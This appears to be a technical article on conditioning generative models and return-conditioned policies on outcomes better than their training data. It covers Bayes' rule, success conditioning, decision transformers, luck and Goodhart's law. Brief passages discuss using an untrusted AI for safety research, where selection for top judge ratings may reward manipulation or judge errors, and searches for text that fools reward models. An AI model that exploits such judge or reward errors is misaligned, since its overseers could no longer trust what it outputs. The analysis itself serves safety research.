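# Conditioning generative models on outcomes better than any in their training data

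## What it means to ask a model for a better result than it has seen

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can then produce new examples, such as sentences, pictures, molecules or moves in a game. Conditioning means sampling from the model given that a stated fact is true. A user can request a smiling face or a five-star review, and the model generates the rest. Usually the data contain many examples of what the user wants. The task is harder when the user requests an outcome better than any in the data. Researchers have tried this with decision transformers, which take a desired score as input and choose actions in a game or control task, and with language models told that a genius wrote the text. Others have proposed conditioning a model on a future in which people have learned to make AI systems safe, then reading the research it predicts.

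A small example shows where the difficulty lies. A teacher has graded 1,000 essays on a scale that runs to 10, but nobody got a 10, so the grades go from 1 to 9. Twenty essays earned a 9. One hundred essays open with a quotation, and eight of those hundred earned a 9. How likely is an essay to open with a quotation, given that it earned a 9? Counting gives 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. Bayes' rule gets there from the other direction:

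P(quotation | 9) = P(9 | quotation) × P(quotation) / P(9) = 0.08 × 0.10 / 0.02 = 0.40

The prior, P(quotation), is the share of all essays that contain a quotation. Multiplying it by P(9 | quotation) and dividing by P(9) gives the posterior, the share of essays with a 9 that contain a quotation.

If we now request a 10, counting gives zero divided by zero because no essay has that grade. Bayes' rule fails in the same way because P(10) is zero, so the data don't determine an answer. A neural network that takes the grade as an input will still produce an essay, since its arithmetic works on any number, but the result depends on how the network generalises.

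How well a model extrapolates can depend very strongly on how it receives the requested value. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, trained text generators on sentences of up to 20 tokens (roughly, words) and then requested lengths from 21 to 30. They kept the data the same and varied how the network received the requested length. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, produced exactly the right length 10 percent of the time when each length had its own learned vector, 93 percent when it received the plain number, and 100 percent when it received many copies of the number. Copying the number was the worst method for a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which produced the right length 8 percent of the time with copies and 62 percent with the plain number.

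Length is also an easy target, because the network received a running count of its own output and only had to learn when to stop. Essay quality has no such counter. Star ratings are a closer match to essay quality, and Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick had much less success with them. Models trained on reviews of two stars and up produced a one-star review on request between 1 and 37 percent of the time, according to a classifier that was itself right only about 65 percent of the time. Extrapolation does sometimes come easily. *Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) describes an image generator whose training labels for smiling were only 0 or 1. Given a value of −1, it drew a frown or an angry face.

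### Labels, prompts and selected outputs

There are three common ways to impose a condition, and they break down differently when the request goes past the data.

One way to ask a model for a better result is to use a label supplied during training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of the training text, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and trained a language model on the result. When they sampled text following the "good" marker, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. But the model had already seen plenty of good text, and this kind of label has no setting above "good", whereas a numerical grade can let the user request a higher score than any in the training data.

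A prompt needs no labels. The user writes "This essay received the highest possible grade" and the model continues. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the difference from a label with a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label the model has to infer the source f from the text so far:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, f) × P(f | text), summed over the sources f

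A label supplies f directly, so the last factor drops out. With a prompt, the factor stays, and a few Reddit-like sentences can shift it. A promise of a top grade in the prompt is therefore only more text, and the model may well continue it as an advertisement for an essay-writing service.

The remaining way is to generate many outputs, keep the ones that pass some test and train the model further on those. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, count such fine-tuning as conditioning, alongside prompting. Describing it exactly requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what happened, and the return is the total reward over a whole attempt. For a model writing an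 essay, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the only reward is the grade at the end, so the return is the grade. In a video game that awards points along the way, the return is the final score.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, starts from the behaviour policy, the one that produced the recorded attempts, and defines a new policy by

π₊(a | s) = P(action a | situation s, the attempt ended in success)

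The new policy acts as the behaviour policy did when it succeeded. Fine-tuning on the successful attempts approximates the new policy. To avoid dividing by zero, Russo requires that success be possible from every situation under the behaviour policy, however small the probability. If the behaviour policy never earns a 10, asking for one violates this requirement.

### Three meanings of "better"

People use "better than the training data" to mean at least three different things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

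Asking for a better result can mean asking for a score above the highest recorded one, as with the grade of 10. *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (2021) formalizes this as a task in which a model must produce samples whose attributes lie beyond the training distribution, and lists designing proteins, materials and molecules as uses. A policy conditioned on a return that no recorded attempt reached must also extrapolate beyond its training data.

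A better result can also mean one that is better than any single author's work, even though every part of it is familiar from the training data. This meaning applies when someone asks whether a text predictor can write better than everyone it has read. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. The model never saw ratings, and nobody asked it for a higher one. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the move most of them would make is often sound. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model can also surpass its sources by following whichever one knows the topic at hand, or by joining facts that no single source held together.

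The most ambitious meaning is a result beyond what any human could produce. Prompts that name a superhuman author ask for this, and requests for research from a future that has solved problems nobody can solve today may do so too. Pooling what people already know may not be enough to produce such a result, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a model capable of doing a task at a superhuman level will not do so when predicting the present, if nobody in the present could plausibly perform at that level. Prompts that ask for an expert or a genius fall between the last two meanings, since the data contain experts but perhaps not a genius of the kind requested.

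### Rare outcomes and unseen ones

In the essay data, 2 percent of essays have a grade of 9, so someone with a model that imitates the essays can sample about fifty to get one 9, keep it, and repeat. If the rate were one in a million, the same procedure would be slow and expensive, but it would still work. If the data had no examples of an outcome, there would be no such samples to keep, and only extrapolation, which means giving a sensible answer outside the range of the data, could help.

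The line between the two is less sharp than it looks, because an outcome can be missing from the record and still be possible. If each essay had a 3-in-1,000 chance of earning a 10, a batch of 1,000 would still contain none about one time in twenty. A teacher who graded several thousand fresh samples from the model might find a 10, and selection could proceed from there. Selection requires the model to produce the outcome at least occasionally, whether or not the data contain it.

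Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compare training a small language model on a task it sometimes solves with training it on one it never solves. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. On stars with three branches of three nodes, it succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the start, and all four reinforcement learning methods they tried taught it to solve the task. On stars with ten branches of ten nodes, it never succeeded, and the same four methods left its success rate at zero, although some were designed for this situation. Reinforcement learning differs from conditioning, but both need a contrast between successful and failed attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, records a similar training run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

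Adding easier problems did help. With five-by-five stars in the training set, the model learned to solve the ten-by-ten ones. A model trained on the five-by-five stars alone solved about 65 percent of the ten-by-ten ones, so generalisation had turned an outcome the model never produced into a common one. The choice of easy problem mattered a great deal. After training on stars with only two branches, the model often explored just two branches before answering, which is too few when there are ten.

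A model can also fail to combine parts it has seen separately. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in diffusion models, which build a sample by removing noise step by step. A typical task is to predict the effect of two drugs together from data on each drug alone. Under suitable assumptions, the single-drug data determine the right answer. Standard models can still fail badly when the typical combined result lies where each separate dataset has few examples, because small errors in what the model learned there come to dominate. The paper conjectures that in some such settings no sampling-time method can fix this efficiently.

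How far a model can extrapolate also depends on the quantity. In *Reward Transport*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a molecule generator with a single control and set it far above its training range. When the control governed logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the average rose to 14.4, although the highest value in the training data was about 5.5. The rise came from larger molecules, which tend to have higher logP. When the control governed a score for drug-likeness, the average peaked at 0.52 and then fell to 0.37, because that score penalises very large molecules. Even the peak was below the training data's average of 0.73. Essay grades are probably more like drug-likeness. Longer sentences and rarer words might raise an essay from a 6 to a 9, but pushing both further might ruin it.

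### Why not search for the highest score

If the aim is a better result, the obvious alternative is to search for whatever output scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what that does to a language model. Maximising expected reward and nothing else puts all the probability on the single top-scoring text, or on a few tied ones, and in practice the output loses fluency and variety. The common remedy penalises the model for moving away from its original distribution, and they prove that the best policy under this penalty has the form of Bayes' rule:

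new probability of a text = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

The original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. β sets how much weight the reward gets, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A text that the grader overrates but no person would write has a tiny prior probability, so a moderate reward leaves it improbable.

Much of the appeal of conditioning for AI safety is that it might get more out of a model than humans have so far produced while keeping the model close to human behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues propose using a model to predict the most useful possible human outputs, such as the results of people doing safety research.

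Those two wishes conflict. As β shrinks, the formula above turns back into a search for the top score. Selection also moves away from the original distribution. Keeping only outcomes of probability p puts the new distribution log₂(1/p) bits from the old one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure the penalty uses. That distance is about 5.6 bits for a grade of 9 and 20 bits for a one-in-a-million outcome, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Closeness to human behaviour is therefore strongest for requests that humans already meet fairly often. For an unseen outcome, the calculation gives no assurance of closeness. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a model could behave arbitrarily outside its training distribution if all one knows is that it was trained on prediction. Their proposal also assumes that the model works by inferring which hidden state of the world would best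 explain the condition it receives.

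## What imitating success optimises, and when a higher bar makes things worse

If success is a plain yes or no, Russo shows exactly how much a policy gains by imitating its own successes. Write π₀ for the behaviour policy, Q(s, a) for the chance of eventual success after action a in situation s, and V(s) for the average chance of success from s. Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy as

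π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as common, and an action that always fails disappears.

Conditioning on success can improve a policy very little. Russo gives the example of two slot machines, one that pays out with probability 0.495 and one with probability 0.505, and a player who picks between them at random and wins half the time. Of the wins, 50.5 percent come from the better machine. The success-conditioned player therefore picks that machine 50.5 percent of the time and wins with probability 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always picking the better machine would win with probability 0.505, so conditioning achieves only 1 percent of the possible improvement. The gain is this small because a win is almost no evidence about which machine the player used. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses the true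 probabilities.

### The problem that success conditioning solves

Many reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by estimating how much a changed policy would gain, then picking the one with the largest estimated gain within a set distance of the old policy. The policies within that distance form the trust region. The methods need this limit because the estimate relies on situations the old policy visited, and a very different policy would reach different ones. Russo proves that the success-conditioned policy is the exact solution to a trust-region problem of this kind, even though nobody sets one up when fine-tuning on successes.

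The distance in this problem is the chi-squared divergence. For a single situation it is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a), summed over the actions a

and the problem weights each situation by how often successful attempts pass through it. The data, and not the user, set the size of the trust region, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / mean of Q(s, a))², with a varying as it does under π₀

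Action-influence is large when the choice of action changes the chance of success by a large proportion. It is zero when the choice makes no difference, or when the behaviour policy always takes the same action.

Action-influence also equals the improvement. In every situation,

relative improvement = χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = I(s)

where relative improvement means the gain from choosing one action by π₊ and then going back to π₀, as a fraction of V(s). For the two slot machines, all three quantities equal 0.0001. If the machines paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the conditioned player would pick the better one 90 percent of the time, the success rate would go from 0.5 to 0.82, and all three quantities would equal 0.64.

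Following π₊ for a whole task, rather than for just one action, raises the chance of success from each situation by at least the fraction I(s). Exact conditioning therefore never makes success less likely, and it fails to help much only when it barely changes the policy. Anyone with both models can detect this by comparing their action probabilities at the situations in the successful attempts, without running either model again.

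A trained network only approximates π₊. Russo bounds the resulting error in the success rate by √(M × Δ / 2), where Δ is the network's excess prediction error on the successful attempts and M measures the mismatch between the situations in those attempts and those that arise under the new policy. For a language model, M is 1, because the next situation is always the text so far plus the chosen word. In a game with dice, M can be larger, because the successful attempts contain good rolls as well as good moves, and the new policy can reproduce only the moves.

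### Rare actions and missing ones

The chi-squared divergence has π₀(a) in the denominator, so it rises sharply when a new policy moves probability to an action that the behaviour policy seldom took. Russo compares it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the usual penalty on language models uses. If an action has probability δ under the behaviour policy, a new policy can raise that probability to at most the order of √δ within a fixed chi-squared limit. Within a fixed KL limit, it can reach the order of 1/log(1/δ), which is far higher when δ is small. For a one-in-a-million action and a limit of 1 in either measure, the maximum probability is about 0.1 percent under chi-squared and 9.5 percent under KL.

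The formula for π₊ supports the same caution, because Q cannot exceed 1 and so no action can become more than 1/V times as common. For example, a chess player might win half of all games and, once in a million games, try an opening that always wins. After conditioning on winning, the player would try it only twice in a million games.

An opening the player never tries stays at probability zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Only a network's generalisation could raise that probability.

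The ceiling of 1/V rises as success becomes harder. In the essay example, 2 percent of essays earned a 9, so an opening sentence that guaranteed a 9 could become fifty times as common. If the brilliant chess opening were the only way to win, V would also be one in a million, and the conditioned player would use the opening every time. The fixed limit in the comparison with KL would no longer apply, because action-influence would be enormous. An obvious remedy for a policy that barely changes is therefore to demand more before counting an attempt as a success.

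### Selecting for luck

When a task's outcome is a number, someone has to decide which values count as success. Suppose the choice is between two bets. Bet A always pays 5. Bet B pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 10, for an average loss of 8. If the data contain 99 plays of A for every play of B, the average return is 4.87.

If success means a return of at least 5, every play of A succeeds and so do one in ten plays of B. Conditioning on success cuts B's share of plays from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the average return rises to 4.99. If the bar is raised to 10, the only successes on record are plays of B, so the conditioned policy always picks B and loses 8 on average.

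Russo's guarantee still holds in the second case. The chance of a return of 10 was one in a thousand under the behaviour policy and is one in ten under the new policy, so the new policy is a hundred times more likely to clear the bar. Someone who judged improvement by how much the policy changed would think it had improved greatly, but it has become much worse at making money. Rawat (2026) explains more generally, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, that conditioning on a high return favours actions whose best outcomes are very good, which is a different problem from finding actions that are good on average.

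Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that the bar need not even be above what a safe action can deliver. In their example one action always returns 1, and two others are gambles that lose on average. The behaviour policy picks each action a third of the time. One of the gambles returns 1 about half the time but averages −2.5. Among attempts that returned 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 earns

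2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although it could have had exactly what it was asked for by always playing safe. A decision transformer that they trained on 100,000 steps of this task did no better than −0.02 at any target.

Filtering for good returns removes the gambler's losses, so in the remaining data the gamble never fails. Paster and colleagues give a precise condition for avoiding this problem. With unlimited data, a perfectly trained policy and a goal that the behaviour policy sometimes reached, the conditioned policy reaches the goal every time if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Conditioning on a return of 10 in the two-bet example violates this condition, because bet B always pays in the episodes with that return. A deterministic environment has no such probabilities to distort, so copying the actions that worked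 once will work again.

Paster and colleagues also tested richer games. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a 128 tile, the return-conditioned policy won at most 57 percent of the time. Using all 5 million training steps instead of 5 percent of them did not improve it. In Connect Four, they used an opponent that refuses to play in the rightmost column one time in five. They report that the return-conditioned policy sometimes plays as though the opponent is certain to make that mistake.

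How bad this looks depends on the comparison. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tests a case with two slot machines, where one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the recorded player used the good machine only a tenth of the time. Each machine then accounts for half of the wins, so the conditioned policy picks between them at random. The paper calls this highly suboptimal, and it is, since always using the good machine would win 90 percent of the time. But the conditioned policy wins 50 percent of the time, while the recorded player won only 18 percent, and this large improvement is exactly what Russo's identity predicts. Conditioning on a win does no harm here because the player's goal is to win. The two-bet example goes wrong because a return of 10 is a poor proxy for a high average return.

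### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, changes what the policy conditions on. A network first sorts the recorded attempts into clusters. A second network predicts what the environment will do next, and the training penalises the first network whenever knowing the cluster makes this prediction easier. A cluster can therefore reflect what the agent did but should not reveal chance outcomes in the environment. The method then computes the average return in each cluster and trains a policy to predict actions from the situation and that average.

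With the two bets, ideal clustering would group all plays of A, with an average of 5, and all plays of B, with an average of −8. Someone who requests a 5 now gets A. A request for 10 matches no cluster, which makes it clear that 10 was always higher than the average of any bet in the data. ESPER earned the full 1.0 on the three-action gamble and won 81 percent of its games of 2048, against 70 percent for a strong method that estimates the value of each action.

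The method's inventors acknowledge that it needs a decent model of the environment, that its adversarial training can be unstable, and that many different clusterings may fit the same data. Yang and colleagues add that it doesn't account for randomness in the rewards themselves, and that two very different behaviours can have the same average return. For example, a driver might pass an obstacle on the left or on the right with equal success, but a policy that blends the two could hit it.

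Yang and colleagues propose conditioning on a learned summary, z, of the rest of the attempt. They require that z carry no information about the next reward or situation beyond what the history and the chosen action provide. In the two-bet example, z could record that the player will choose B but not that B will pay. To use the policy, they sample many values of z, estimate the average return for each, and condition on the best one. They prove that the policy's true average return then matches the estimate, provided that the data reflect the environment's real probabilities and training introduces no errors. The proof covers only values of z that have some probability under the data, so it gives no guarantee for an outcome beyond them.

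Their experiments suggest that luck hurts performance most when the data are poor. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses ice and often slips sideways, they replaced a share of the recorded actions with random ones. At 30 percent, the decision transformer performed about as well as their method. At 70 percent, it did little better than a model that copied the data, while their method still learned to play reasonably well.

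Rawat reports a milder case in a simulated shop that sells perishable stock to customers whose demand varies at random. The recorded prices were already sensible, and the target return was close to what the best pricing policy could earn. A return-conditioned policy reached 97.0 percent of the best possible average return, and plain copying reached 96.8 percent. The randomness did no visible harm with this realistic target, but conditioning added very little.

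### How high to set the bar

Neither a low bar nor a high one is safe to recommend in general, and Russo gives a formula for the trade-off. It starts from a definition of success that makes the success rate equal to the average return. Russo scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its return, so an attempt with a return of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of the label. Conditioning on this label improves both the success rate and the average return.

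A bar such as "return above 0.8" is a substitute for this faithful label. For one step from a given situation, Russo proves that

gain from the bar / gain from the faithful label = amplification × alignment

Amplification is √(I_bar / I), where I_bar is the action-influence under the bar and I is the action-influence under the faithful label. Alignment is the correlation, across the behaviour policy's actions, between an action's probability of clearing the bar and its average outcome. Amplification is never negative, so the sign of the alignment determines whether conditioning on the bar helps or hurts. If there are only two actions and their average outcomes differ, alignment is either 1 or −1, unless both clear the bar equally often, in which case it is undefined. In the two-bet example, alignment is 1 for a bar of 5 and −1 for a bar of 10.

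Russo illustrates the formula with 100 slot machines, which the behaviour policy uses equally often. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but usually pay close to 0 or close to 1. The special one averages 0.9 and nearly always pays something near that. The ninety-nine differ in how extreme they are. If they all sat in the middle of Russo's range, conditioning would have these effects:

| What counts as success | How often the policy uses the special machine | Average reward |
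|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| The faithful label | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| A reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| A reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A bar at 0.8 picks out the special machine more sharply than the faithful label does, because the special machine clears it about 92 percent of the time and an ordinary one about 30 percent. Amplification is 2.6 and alignment is 1. The special machine clears a bar at 0.99 only 1.5 percent of the time, because its rewards cluster around 0.9, while an ordinary machine clears it 6.4 percent of the time. Alignment is then −1, and the policy ends up worse than before any conditioning. In Russo's own version, where the ordinary machines differ, alignment declines more gradually, but the improvement also turns negative.

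In practice, it is hard to tell when a bar is too high. Doing so requires estimating each action's average return, which success conditioning was meant to avoid. The size of the policy change is no longer a guide either, because it measures improvement at clearing the bar rather than in average return. For a language model that writes essays, too high a bar might favour a risky style that graders occasionally love but usually hate.

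### When the score itself is wrong

In the cases so far, a high return was worth having even when it came from luck. But the score is often only an imperfect measure of what people want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conditioning on a very high score is one way to make it a target.

Suppose that the true quality of essays follows a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and that the teacher's marks are accurate except for one in 10,000, where a slip of the pen adds 100 points. Essays with marks above 80 have an average quality of about 84, since nearly all of those marks are accurate. But essays with marks above 120 have an average quality of 60, the same as the whole pile, so raising the bar that far loses the entire gain. Only about one essay in a billion has a true quality above 120, which is six standard deviations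 above the mean. Practically every mark above 120 is therefore a slip, and slips are equally likely on good and bad essays.

If the bar goes up to 200, quality starts to matter again, because a slip of 100 is no longer enough by itself, and the average climbs to about 102. For the benefit to vanish for good, there must be no largest typical slip. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, make this precise. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and prove that

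E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

Raising the bar without limit brings the expected true value back to where it was before any selection. This holds if the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite mean, and X is subexponential. Subexponential means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them nearly always accounts for most of it. Errors that follow a power law or a log-normal distribution qualify. V must also have a much lighter upper tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows.

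They also prove that the expected true value grows without limit as the bar rises, however light or heavy the tail of V is, if two conditions hold. The first is that the error is independent of V and has a tail so light that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as with normal or bounded errors. The second is that V has a finite mean but no upper limit.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay that the paper grew out of, explains why the tail matters so much. With a normal distribution, each extra step becomes harder than the last. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, less than 1 percent are also at least five above it. A very high total therefore most likely combines a fairly high V with a fairly high X. If V and X have the same spread, half of the excess is real, because it comes from V. With heavy tails, each extra step becomes easier, so a very high total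 most likely comes almost entirely from whichever of the two has the heavier tail.

The essay applies this to using an untrusted AI for safety research. Suppose one could sample documents and keep only those that human judges rate extremely highly. V would be a plan's real quality and X the judges' error. Under the theorem's assumptions, heavy-tailed errors would make the top-rated plan no better than a random document. Methods for separating skill from luck would not solve this problem. Averaging over repeated attempts cancels luck because luck varies between attempts, but a judge who always overrates a certain style will still overrate it on average.

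Keeping the new policy close to the old one in KL divergence is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Such a policy behaves like the original almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. If those enormous scores are errors, the policy may be no better than the original.

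Critics have attacked the independence assumption more than any other. One commenter on the essay objects that a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation would destroy the judges' usual reliability, and that the resulting errors would look nothing like random noise. Kwa and colleagues agree that the assumption probably fails in practice, and they give an example of how fragile the good case is. Let V be standard normal, and let the error be normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but exactly zero otherwise. The judge is now erratic on ordinary work and perfect on outstanding work. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary work with large errors, so the expected true value approaches a finite limit as the score rises, whereas it would grow without limit if the judge were equally erratic on all work. (They put the limit at 0, but it should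 be 1, because a high total still favours the top of the ordinary range.)

When the error depends on the true value, selecting for higher scores can also push the true value below where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that value and error are independent and construct a strong case. In their example, true value is positive with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail whose largest values occur mostly where true value is low. For one choice of tail, selecting scores above a large threshold m leaves an expected true value of about 1/m². At a threshold of 10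 that is roughly 0.01, a hundredth of the mean without selection. The example is constructed, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that when value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, the true value keeps rising with the threshold even if the two are correlated.

Much therefore depends on how real errors are distributed, and the evidence is thin. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that learn to score text as human raters would. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of them. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though one was ambiguous. A deliberate search for strings that would fool one of the models found only modest scores. These results are mildly reassuring, but we can learn little from samples of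 this size about one-in-a-million outputs, which are the kind that a request for an unprecedented score concerns. Kwa and colleagues also cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which hard optimisation against small reward models did reduce true quality, and they suspect that dependence between error and value was responsible.

Chi-squared divergence gives a firmer guarantee than KL, and it requires neither independence nor light tails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that if the measured score and the true one have correlation r under the original policy, then

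true gain ≥ (1/r) × (measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations. Keeping the top fraction p of a model's outputs gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1, so it is possible to see how far the guarantee reaches. Take a normally distributed score with a correlation of 0.9, which is better than most graders could hope for. Keeping the top tenth guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. For the top fiftieth, the share of essays that earned a 9, the measured gain is 2.4 but the subtracted term is 3.1, and the guarantee is gone. The true gain may well still be positive, since the bound allows for the worst possible errors. One of the essay's authors, commenting later on the chi-squared result, expects it to be useful mainly where the original policy is already capable.

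## Return-conditioned policies and targets above the data

Return-conditioned policies take the desired return as an input. Part of their appeal is the hope that setting this input high enough will produce better play than the data contain.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed the basic idea, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train agents. Many reinforcement learning methods predict the reward that an action will bring. Upside-down reinforcement learning takes the reward as an input and predicts the action. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the training loss as

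loss = ‖a − π(s, r)‖²

where a is the recorded action, s is the situation and r is the reward that followed. In a task with many steps, the return replaces r, and the network can also receive the number of steps. After training, the user sets r to the maximum and the network outputs an action.

The early versions worked online, so the agent kept acting and adding new attempts to its data. If it was asked for a return slightly higher than any in its data and achieved it by chance, that success became training data. Offline reinforcement learning rules this out because the learner has only a fixed dataset of past attempts.

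### The decision transformer

The best-known offline version comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. They write each recorded attempt as a sequence that a language-model architecture can process:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s and a are the situation and the action at each step, and R̂ is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. If a three-step attempt earns rewards of 2, 0 and 5, its returns-to-go are 7, 5 and 5.

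During training, the transformer receives a window of recent steps, usually 20 or 30, and learns to predict each action from everything before it in the window, including the current return-to-go. The data contain good and bad attempts, so the transformer can learn how actions that precede high returns differ from those that precede low ones.

To use the model, the user sets the first return-to-go to a target. The model picks an action, the environment gives a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target. If the first target is 7 and the first action earns 2, the next target is 5. This repeats until the attempt ends.

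Chen and colleagues tested the decision transformer on D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded attempts at simulated control tasks, most of them with walking robots. A score of 100 matches an expert. The "medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, the "medium-replay" data from such a policy while it was still learning, and the "medium-expert" data from a medium policy and an expert in equal parts. On the medium and medium-replay data, the decision transformer averaged 56.1, while a network that imitated only the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7. With plenty of data, requesting a high return did about as well as filtering the data for the best attempts.

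The decision transformer had a clear advantage when data were scarce. Trained on 1 percent of the available recordings of the Atari game Breakout, it scored 267.5, compared with 28.5 for imitating only the best tenth of those recordings and 138.9 for imitating all of them. Filtering discards poor attempts, which still contain information about how the game works.

### A short route from random walks

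Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of 20 points joined by one-way links. A walker earns 0 at the goal and −1 for each step spent anywhere else, so shorter routes have higher returns. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each and include no demonstrations of good routes.

The model isn't told in advance how short the best route is. At each point, it first predicts a return-to-go, which amounts to the number of steps remaining. The program multiplies the probability of a route of k steps by (11 − k)¹⁰. This factor is about 59,000 times as large for a two-step route as for an eight-step route. If eight-step routes were a thousand times as common in the random walks, the model would still choose the two-step target about 59 times as often. After choosing a target, the model predicts an action that fits it.

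The resulting routes were nearly as short as possible. Most followed a segment of some recorded walk, but 15.8 percent were new, made of pieces from different walks. For example, one walk might go from A to B and then wander until time runs out, while another starts at C, passes through B and reaches the goal on the next step. Neither walk goes from A to the goal, but the model chooses a new target at every point, so it can follow the first walk to B and then the second to the goal.

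The weighting favours short routes only if the model already gives them some probability. Chen and colleagues used this weighting only in this example. In their other experiments, they set one target at the start and then only subtracted from it.

A decision transformer showed a similar improvement over random play in a grid game where the player must pick up a key in one room and later use it to open a door. Random play succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, while a decision transformer trained on 10,000 random attempts succeeded 94.6 percent of the time. Roughly 300 of those training attempts had succeeded, so the model did not need to achieve a return higher than any in its data.

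### Asking for more than the record holds

For eight tasks, Chen and colleagues plotted the return the model achieved against the return they requested. The two rose together on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong and on two of the walking robots. On Seaquest, a submarine game, requesting more than the best recorded return still produced a higher score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

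The Seaquest result is weaker evidence than it looks. The target in the main experiment was 1,450, about five times the highest return in the dataset, so that highest return was about 290. The decision transformer averaged 1,129, but a network that copied the recorded play without a target averaged 969. On Qbert, the target was also about five times the recorded maximum. Copying averaged 2,464, which is itself about five times that maximum, and the decision transformer averaged 2,216. Copying should not beat the best recorded episode by such a margin, so the recorded returns and the test scores may be on different scales. In any case, requesting a high return raised the average score about 17 percent above copying on Seaquest and did not improve it on Qbert.

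In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) showed that return conditioning doesn't need a transformer. Their method, also called RvS, uses a small feedforward network that takes the current situation and the average reward per remaining step needed to reach the target. It matched the decision transformer on most of the walking tasks, which suggests to Rawat that the conditioning matters more than the architecture.

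The architecture does seem to matter when the requested return is far above the data. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested RvS and the decision transformer with increasingly high targets on Walker2d, one of the simulated robots. On the medium-replay data, where most returns are low, RvS's return followed the target until the target reached about the best recorded return, then dropped steeply. On the medium and medium-expert data, it stayed fairly steady. The decision transformer's return didn't collapse on any of the three datasets.

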